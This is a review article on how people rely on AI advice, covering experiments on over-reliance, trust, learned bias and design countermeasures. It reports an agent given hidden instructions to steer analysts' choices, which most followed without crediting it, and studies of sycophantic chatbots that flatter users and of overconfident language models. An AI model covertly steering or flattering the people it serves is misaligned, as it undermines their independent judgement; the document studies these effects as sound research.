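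Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was nearly always wrong, people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. The researchers also checked three stronger models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so someone used to such models could reasonably expect a useful answer. Even under the payment rule, it made sense for participants to give an answer they thought was more likely right than wrong.

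The effect of payment is the best evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Paying people didn't improve the advice, but it led them to ask for it less and be right more often. At least some unpaid participants had apparently followed advice they could have recognised as doubtful. It is still unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

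Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. Divided attention doesn't explain these results well, because the people answering film questions had nothing on the screen to check the AI against, whereas the students in the flight simulator had accurate gauges that they failed to check.

### An agent that argues for one side

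The pathology researchers could count reversals because each expert had first answered alone. People who work alongside an AI agent often give no separate first answer, and many of their decisions have no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided both problems by using a randomised trial. Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested, published a summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, in October 2026.

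Fifty analysts spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and otherwise to stop it. The analysts had to make four decisions on the way to a recommendation, and both options were defensible each time. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes them, the decisions were:

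- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time (a method called difference-in-differences) or to compare levels with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect on the enrolled farms or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, so together the choices could determine whether the service met the board's target. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its view if the data clearly supported the other option.

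KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time across four decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. On 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also influenced analysts who had already made up their minds. When it disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

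The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points) that wasn't statistically significant. The earlier decisions seem to have mattered more. In an analysis that wasn't planned in advance, the agent's four assigned positions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

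Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of the agent's influence, because the researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and someone persuaded by a good argument would naturally give the argument without its source. Analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they had noticed making them. Turner is concerned that an analysis can look sound, and have correct code and calculations, while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

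The trial's main limitation is that the agent was instructed to advocate. An agent that presented both sides might have had much less influence. No analyst worked with an equally persistent human colleague, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from AI in particular. The researchers tested only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not the farming business. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard than usual, although an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the choice of statistical test.

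However, an agent can favor some options even without secret instructions. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A hundred analysts using that agent might reach similar conclusions simply because they shared it.

The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that have right answers. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without AI. The analyses done without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But only 11 people worked without AI, so the 55% represents six people. According to 新智元, they had chosen to work that way, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits.

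The evidence on whether expertise protects people is mixed. The pathologists tended to rely less on the AI if they had more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates. In Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, though 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The Transmitter describes two earlier studies in which experts did no better than others. In one, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer aid, and the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid. In the other, a manipulated listing price influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the students admitted it and most of the agents denied it.

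### Counting the same evidence twice

When a person and an AI reach the same conclusion, the person may take the agreement as confirmation. That's reasonable only if the AI used evidence the person hadn't already considered. Suppose a radiologist sees three signs of a fracture in an X-ray and two signs against one, all equally reliable. An AI that has picked up only the two negative signs reports no fracture. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should still favour a fracture by three to two. A radiologist who counts the report as two new signs will decide against a fracture by four to three.

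Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Northwestern University, worked out when this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, would make a person less accurate. They represent each party's evidence as a number that is positive if it favours one answer and negative if it favours the other, with a larger size for stronger evidence. A person who ignores the overlap adds the two numbers:

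decision score = own evidence + trust × AI's evidence

Trust is 1 if the person takes the AI's evidence at full strength and less than 1 if they discount it. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In the model, a weak AI can make such a person less accurate than they would be alone if:

overlap > 1 − trust/2

For someone with full trust, that means any overlap above 50%. At 90% overlap, the AI's help improves the person's accuracy only if its evidence is at least 80% as informative as their own. If they halve their trust, 60% is enough. Distrust can therefore protect people who double-count, but it also wastes good advice when the AI is strong.

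The predicted harm is small when trust isn't excessive. With full trust and 90% overlap, a person who would be right 76% of the time alone would be right about 75% of the time in the worst case. With complete overlap, worst-case accuracy is still almost 75%. The loss can be larger if the person treats the AI's evidence as stronger than it is.

MIT's press release of November 2026, carried by WebWire as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, presents the harm from double-counting as a key finding and warns that a pair may do worse than either member alone. But the paper's formulas include only cases in which the pair does worse than the person or worse than the AI, and none in which it does worse than both. The model also assumes that people may double-count. An earlier model, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), assumed that they always do.

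Kong and colleagues tested their model on existing data from ChatBench, an online study in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw a response from a language model (GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b) and answered again. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Help from a model raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%.

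The data didn't fit the idea that people completely ignore overlap, but they couldn't show how much overlap people noticed. They were also a poor test of whether double-counting reduces accuracy. People gave the AI only about 0.29 of the ideal weight, and at that weight double-counting could reduce accuracy only if the overlap were above 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Mathematics had the highest overlap of any subject, at about 20%.

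Low trust was the bigger problem in these data. People working with GPT-4o got 85% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88%. People working with Llama got 80% right, while Llama alone got 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the estimate of 0.29 may exaggerate how unreasonable people were. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence on a question by how often the model got it right in up to 50 attempts. The participants saw only one response and couldn't know that figure. Someone who can't tell a question the model always gets right from one it usually gets wrong has good reason to be cautious on both.

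### Whether pairs beat their better member

Research across many tasks also suggests that people often fail to make full use of a good AI. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

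These experiments used older systems, but later results don't look much better. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies that found human-AI pairs almost never achieved full complementarity. Results depended strongly on how the work was organised and on the user's expertise.

A human-AI team can do worse than its better member even when the AI helps the person a great deal. The people in ChatBench improved by 21 percentage points, but their results with GPT-4o count as a failure of complementarity because the AI alone did better still. For a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI, the relevant comparison is between doctors with the AI and doctors alone. If the hospital is also willing to let the AI decide by itself, it needs to compare the doctors using the AI with whichever does better alone, the doctors or the AI.

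### What counts as relying too much

An experiment can measure over-reliance only if there is a right answer. The Anthropic trial was designed not to have one, so it measured influence instead. The analysts who followed the agent 86% of the time made no mistake, because the options they chose were defensible. Any harm would come from losing an independent opinion. If two analysts disagree about how to measure productivity, their board learns that the conclusion depends on that choice, but if both take the agent's preference, the board sees agreement and may be too confident.

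Even when a question has a right answer, that answer doesn't settle whether a person should have rejected the AI's advice. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI. The AI is right on 90, and the person would be right on 70 alone, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree on 34 questions, and the person couldn't tell the 27 where the AI is right from the 7 where the AI is wrong.

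| What the person does when they disagree | Total right | Right answers given up for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 90 | 7 |
| Follows the AI half the time, at random | 80 | 3.5 |
| Never follows the AI | 70 | 0 |

Always following the AI is the best policy here, but it gives the worst score for over-reliance. If a warning label led the person to follow the AI only half the time, the number of mistakes would double. An experiment that counted only wrong advice accepted would still show over-reliance falling by half. To do better than 90, the person needs a way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

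In the ChatBench data, people who disagreed with GPT-4o ended up with its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question to pick the answer more likely to be right. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, a similar rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than people's own decisions. People could read the model's response and judge its reasoning, which apparently helped more with the weaker model. So whether people should defer more depends on the AI and on how much of its reasoning they can check.

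Experiments can also mislead about how often over-reliance causes harm. If people follow 65% of wrong instructions, as the students in the flight simulator did, over-reliance leads to the wrong decision about a third of the time when the machine is wrong half the time, but less than 1% of the time when the machine is wrong once in a hundred times. Researchers often plant many errors because a short session with a very reliable machine would contain too few to study, so the rate of bad decisions in these experiments is a poor guide to the rate at work.

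The share of wrong advice that people follow might carry over better, but it probably changes with reliability too. People who have seen a machine be right a thousand times have less reason to check it than people who keep seeing it make mistakes. An experiment with many planted errors could therefore overstate the total harm but understate how likely people are to miss a rare error. The pathology study didn't plant errors, but its program was seriously wrong on many of the images, so the study can't show what experts would do with a program that almost never fails.

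## Experiments on trust and bias over repeated interaction

Most of the advice experiments measured how people respond to one recommendation at a time. Someone who uses the same machine for weeks also learns from it, which changes how they use it. Their trust may come to match the machine's ability, or it may settle too high or too low. Their own judgement can change too, even on questions they answer without help.

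### The bases of trust

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives a widely used account of how trust develops. It defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In its model, beliefs about a machine produce trust, and trust produces an intention to rely on the machine, which leads to reliance unless something prevents it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

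Trust can rest on beliefs about a machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers meant it to do). A driver may trust lane-keeping software because it has held the lane for months, because they know it follows painted lines, or because the manufacturer designed it for motorways. A driver who knows only that the software has worked for months has no reason to expect trouble on a road with worn markings, but one who knows it follows painted lines does.

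Besides calibration, Lee and See consider resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's abilities change. If a driver trusts lane-keeping equally on clearly and badly marked roads, that trust has no resolution, even if its level is right on average. Trust has functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions, as when a driver trusts a car's lane-keeping but not its emergency braking. It has temporal specificity if it keeps up with changes over time, for instance by falling when rain starts to hide the lane markings.

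### How trust can stay wrong

People's trust in a machine affects how much they rely on it, which in turn affects how many of its errors they see. Suppose a coding agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 20, and a user checks its first ten tasks. There is a 60% chance that the user finds no serious mistakes. If the user then stops checking, they may go on believing that the agent is almost flawless while it makes about ten serious mistakes in the next 200 tasks.

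Distrust can last for the same reason. A user who sees a mistake in the first task and gives up on the agent never sees the 95% of tasks it would have got right. Lee and See cite operators in paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Some errors are obvious without checking, such as a car crossing a line, but sharing control can hide others. A driver who always corrects the steering early never finds out whether the motor would have corrected it, so even an attentive driver may learn little about how the system performs alone. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, wrote that researchers still didn't fully understand how trust builds and changes while people use a system.

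### After a machine makes a mistake

Trust usually drops after a failure and recovers only partly. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports average trust scores of 65.3 before people worked with a robot and 76.5 after it delivered some material and displayed a happy face. The robot then failed a delivery, as the experiment had planned. When it showed a sad face and apologised, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. This implies a low point of about 57. In a second task, the apology recovered 38% of the loss, and trust ended at 61.0. These averages can't separate the effect of the apology from that of time passing.

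The kind of failure also matters. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot arm, which placed four of the seven pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to pick up a piece and carried on as if it were holding one. Some people saw the same failure three times, while others saw all three kinds.

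Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the failures were all of one kind than when they varied. The difference in perceived intelligence was clearest at the second failure, when one group saw the same kind of problem again and the other saw a new one. A person who sees a fault repeat can infer a single cause and plan around it, but has less idea what might go wrong next when the faults vary.

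The researchers also varied how the robot reacted to its failures. It either said nothing, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or apologised and explained the failure. When it explained a misplaced or dropped piece, it also fixed the problem. People rated the robot higher when it showed any awareness of its failure, particularly after misplaced and dropped pieces. The vague apology improved ratings without a fix, so a fix wasn't necessary. But because the robot fixed these two problems whenever it explained them, the experiment can't separate the effects of explaining and fixing.

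Promises are riskier because the robot may break them. A delivery robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) says "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again". Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a broken promise lowered trust more than no response did. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies and explanations lose their effect as failures add up, and denying a failure can be worse than saying nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with repeated failures in which none of the usual responses restored trust to its earlier level, though the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover.

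Yet trust can grow while a machine keeps making errors. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot rose over several sessions even though its error rate stayed constant. Logistics workers came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. In another experiment, the first failure damaged trust more than later ones did. If people are learning which errors to expect, their trust may be getting more accurate as well as higher.

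Most of these experiments count a rise in trust as success, but a robot that fails in half its puzzles doesn't deserve full trust, even if it apologises well. An apology can justify more trust if it shows that the robot detects its own errors. Suppose a robot makes ten errors in 100 actions and reports eight. A partner who checks only when the robot reports a problem will miss two errors, compared with ten if the robot never reported any. But the partner may start to assume that an action succeeded whenever the robot reports no problem, which makes the two unreported errors harder to catch.

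### Learning an AI's bias

People can also adopt a machine's errors in their own judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first showed each of 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces. Each set appeared for half a second, and people judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

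Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. It amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. If the faces gave no clue to the answers, and 53% of the answers were "more sad", a network would match the most answers by choosing "more sad" every time. A network trained on random answers with this slight imbalance did that. When a network was trained on accurate answers with the same imbalance, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

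Next, 50 new people judged faces alone and then did 300 trials with the biased network. On each trial they answered, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched 33% of the time when the network disagreed. More importantly, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at baseline to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's judgement of the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

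In the human-only control, people took the network's place. They studied other people's answers and then judged new faces. They chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which wasn't significantly more often than the original group did. Another 50 people then worked with this group's answers and didn't become more biased.

That result could have arisen because the network's answers were more biased than people's or because participants knew the answers came from an AI. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions in which they misled participants about the source.

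| Real source | Source participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | First answers that were "more sad", first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant change |

Both explanations were partly right. People learned more bias when the answers came from the network, and also when they believed they were working with an AI. But learning from the network could have been reasonable, because it was right about 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people who had trained it. Someone who followed it could have become slightly more accurate while also becoming more biased.

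In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and one made random errors of the same average size. The biased program raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, while the program with random errors did not significantly shift them. The accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-up tests where people used one program throughout, both the harm from the biased program and the benefit from the accurate one grew over time. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them about equally.

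The third experiment used pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of them, well above their share of the profession. The 100 people who saw the pictures chose a white man as most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials beforehand and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

These experiments covered one pass through the feedback loop, without retraining the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the bias lasted. Pedreschi (2025) describes a larger version of this loop, in which users' choices become training data for models that then shape later choices.

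### Chatbots that agree too much

A sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whatever the user already thinks, can reinforce a bias it doesn't have itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how such agreement affects people in a dispute. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

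People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In another of the experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them rate it lower but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement, so a label alone seems to offer little protection.

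The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the difference could have come from the agreeable chatbot making people more certain, the critical one making them less certain, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks.

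People with the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. In a separate test with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with an agreeable chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one. So criticism may explain part of what Cheng and colleagues found. However, Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. A chatbot meant to be neutral might therefore also make people more certain than they would have been alone.

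Over the three weeks, the agreeable chatbot affected people's relationships more than their certainty. Its users rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as friends and family. These effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where agreement was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

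A chatbot that disagrees with people can change their minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced and 33% of those whose chatbot reinforced their view. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was significant.

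The best evidence that agreeable chatbots don't always entrench people's views comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. People first said which way they leaned, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people with opposite leanings apart.

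Conlon and Schwardmann argue that people took useful information from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. In tasks with a right answer, the chatbot made decisions somewhat more accurate. A version instructed to be more agreeable brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than having no chatbot did. However, these were separate decisions about money and policy. Someone who wants to hear that they were right in an argument may be less inclined to discount the flattery, and the chatbot has heard only one side of the argument.

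Agreement does most harm when it removes the evidence that would correct someone. In a classic psychology task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12, which fits. But the true rule is any increasing numbers, which they would discover only by testing a sequence that breaks their guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) compared chatbot feedback that confirmed people's guesses with feedback that contradicted them. Conlon and Schwardmann cite research with this task as evidence that AI can strengthen the habit of seeking only confirmation.

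Market pressure could push developers toward more agreeable chatbots or less agreeable ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that 55% of 500 people preferred the agreeable chatbot after trying all three, mostly because they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-agreeable version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to like some agreement, but not as much as possible.

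### Agreeing on names

Influence in both directions can also help a person and an AI system combine their information. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), 69 people each played a naming game with a program. Each pair sorted ten notched circles into up to three categories, A, B and C. The person saw grey images showing brightness, size and notch angle, while the program received data on brightness and colour, so neither could sort the circles reliably alone.

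The person and the program took turns proposing a name, and the other accepted or rejected it. There were 200 proposals in all. In the main version, the program accepted a proposal with probability:

r = min(1, P(category | proposed name) / P(category | current name))

The category is the group the program puts the circle in, based on what it can detect. Suppose the program currently labels a circle B and has put it in its "reddish" group. If it estimates that 60% of Bs are reddish but only 30% of As are, it accepts the name A half the time. If the percentages are reversed, it always accepts A. The program therefore accepts names that fit its evidence and sometimes ones that don't, which keeps it from getting stuck on an early choice.

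Okumura and colleagues compared this program with one that accepted every name and one that rejected every name. They measured how closely each party's final names matched those a statistical model would assign if it had both sets of information. A score of 1 meant a perfect match.

| Program's rule | Program's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts according to its evidence | 0.77 | 0.73 |
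| Always accepts | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Always rejects | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The program did much better when it could accept names from the person. The differences between people's scores weren't significant, and neither was the program's advantage over the version that always accepted. So the experiment shows that the program gained from the person's information, but not that the selective rule was better than always accepting. People also judged proposals by their own evidence, so even the program that always accepted had a selective partner. People accepted about 85% of the names they should always accept according to the formula, and about 20% of those they should never accept.

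### Whether a loop corrects or amplifies

A simple model helps explain why the face experiment increased errors and the naming game reduced them. Let b be a person's bias and g the factor by which an AI trained on that person's answers multiplies it. In each round, the person moves a fraction w of the way towards the AI's bias, while outside evidence removes a fraction c of their own:

next b = b + w(gb − b) − cb

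The bias grows if w(g − 1) is greater than c. In the face experiment, a human bias of 3 points became an AI bias of 15, so g was about 5. If people moved a tenth of the way towards the AI each round, outside evidence would have to remove at least 40% of their bias each round to stop it growing. With an accurate AI, g is 0 and the bias shrinks even without outside evidence.

The person's bias depends heavily on whether developers keep retraining the AI on the person's answers. If the AI's bias stays at 15 points and w and c are both 0.1, the person's bias settles at 7.5 points. With retraining, the same values make the bias grow by 30% per round until it approaches a limit. Real values of w and c would vary with the task and how much people trust the AI.

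The model leaves out what each party knows. In the naming game, the person and the program had different information, so a disagreement could reveal something new. A chatbot that only repeats a user's account of a quarrel adds no information, but one that also supplies facts or a counterargument can correct the user while sounding agreeable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot gave more opposing arguments and facts.

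Experiments provide little evidence about what happens after the first few sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues' study lasted three weeks, which is long for this field, but its chatbots kept no memory between conversations, unlike many that people now use. Moghaddam and Alipour found that researchers measure momentary states, such as engagement, far more often than slower changes, such as a growing shared understanding of a task. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other over long conversations, but the evidence for this is mostly case reports. To test whether such mutual reinforcement lasts, researchers could retrain an AI every week on its users' answers for several months, give only some users regular feedback on what was correct, and then measure everyone's judgement without the AI.

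## Experiments on design measures against over-reliance

Designers have tried many ways to stop people from accepting wrong advice from machines. Some make people think before they see the machine's answer, some tell them more about the answer, and some limit when the machine gives advice or acts. Making people suspicious of all advice would also reduce over-reliance, but it could lead them to reject right advice too, so the most useful experiments report how often people accept each kind.

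### Making people think first

People who see a machine's answer first tend to stay close to it. Asking them to answer before they see it gives them something to compare it with. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision and makes people reason.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues published the best-known test in 2021, with 199 participants. They compared ordinary AI explanations with three designs that forced people to answer first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or ask for it. Participants followed wrong advice less often with the forcing designs than with explanations. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

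Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce an AI's influence on their judgments.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives a hint of how answering first affects reliance. It analyses 206 cases in which an AI disagreed with a person's first answer. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. This is useful if confident people are usually right, but otherwise they keep their wrong answers. The analysis covers only 27 people, and it compares levels of confidence, so it can't show that answering first reduces over-reliance. Answering first may also do little to protect people against an agent that argues,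 as Anthropic's trial with analysts suggested.

Many AI tools now propose a plan before they do the work, which gives people more to check than a single answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

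The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the paper recommends that exercise. But this group did significantly better only than the what-if group, not the group that did no exercise. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the assumptions group less accurate than the group with no exercise. It also found that people did better on plans with errors, although the raw results show they did worse. The researchers may therefore have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in the second analysis, in which case looking for assumptions did help. Until they clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

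People rated the combination of both exercises as most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. So designers can't rely on users' ratings to tell which measures work.

### Explanations

In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations, which might be expected to help people notice bad answers, made people agree with an AI more often whether it was right or wrong. In five studies with 731 people, published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, a line drawn through a maze lets someone check a proposed exit by following it, whereas a page of directions may take as long to check as the maze takes to solve.

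In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations from language models on people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. High-school graduates judged answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones from DeepSeek R1.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
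|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Showing arguments for and against the answer looks best, because people then accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. However, each version had only 25 participants, who made about 100 judgements of wrong answers between them, so the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, could easily be chance.

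*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications, or both. People who saw both additions followed 77% of the right advice, compared with 68% for those who saw only the overall verdict. But they also rejected less of the wrong advice, 35% compared with 44%. Their overall accuracy was higher (67% compared with 62%) because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted all of its advice.

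Showing people the AI's two verdicts separately had an effect only when the verdicts agreed. In those cases, it reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. People seem to have treated the second verdict as independent confirmation, although both came from the same model. Mishra and colleagues point out that the display described how the AI had reached its advice but gave no further evidence about the car, so the advice was no easier to check.

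### Showing uncertainty

A machine can also express its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not sure, but". According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), several studies have found that expressing uncertainty can make people rely less on a language model. This helps only if the model expresses less confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Moghaddam and Alipour describe research in which language models rarely expressed doubt unless prompted, and were badly overconfident when they did state their confidence. That overconfidence led people to rely on them more and make more errors.

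Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability without making their decisions more accurate. If every answer is scored at 80%, the scores don't show which answers are wrong. Scores are more useful when they vary, because a person who would be right 70% of the time alone could accept answers scored at 95% and work out those scored at 55% themselves.

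Conformal prediction is another way to express uncertainty. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. An easy case might get one answer and a hard case five, so the size of the set shows how uncertain the system is. Moghaddam and Alipour cite evidence that these sets improve people's decisions. But the guarantee holds only on average, for cases like those used to calibrate the system, and it may fail when the cases change. A large set also leaves the person to do most of the deciding.

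### Help only when it is needed

If a system gives advice only when it is likely to improve a decision, people have less advice to evaluate and may take it more seriously. Researchers have built systems that predict when advice would help. But people also have to accept the advice, and they may not like a system that gives it only some of the time.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group got no advice on two of the first six decisions, and the researchers told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be useful. They then compared how often people in each group changed their answer to the AI's on the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

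Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of answers changed with the selective AI and 38% with the other AI. Among everyone else, 68% changed with the selective AI and 73% with the other. The difference in effect between the two groups was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to weigh advice against their own views, so they are more willing to listen to an AI that gives less of it.

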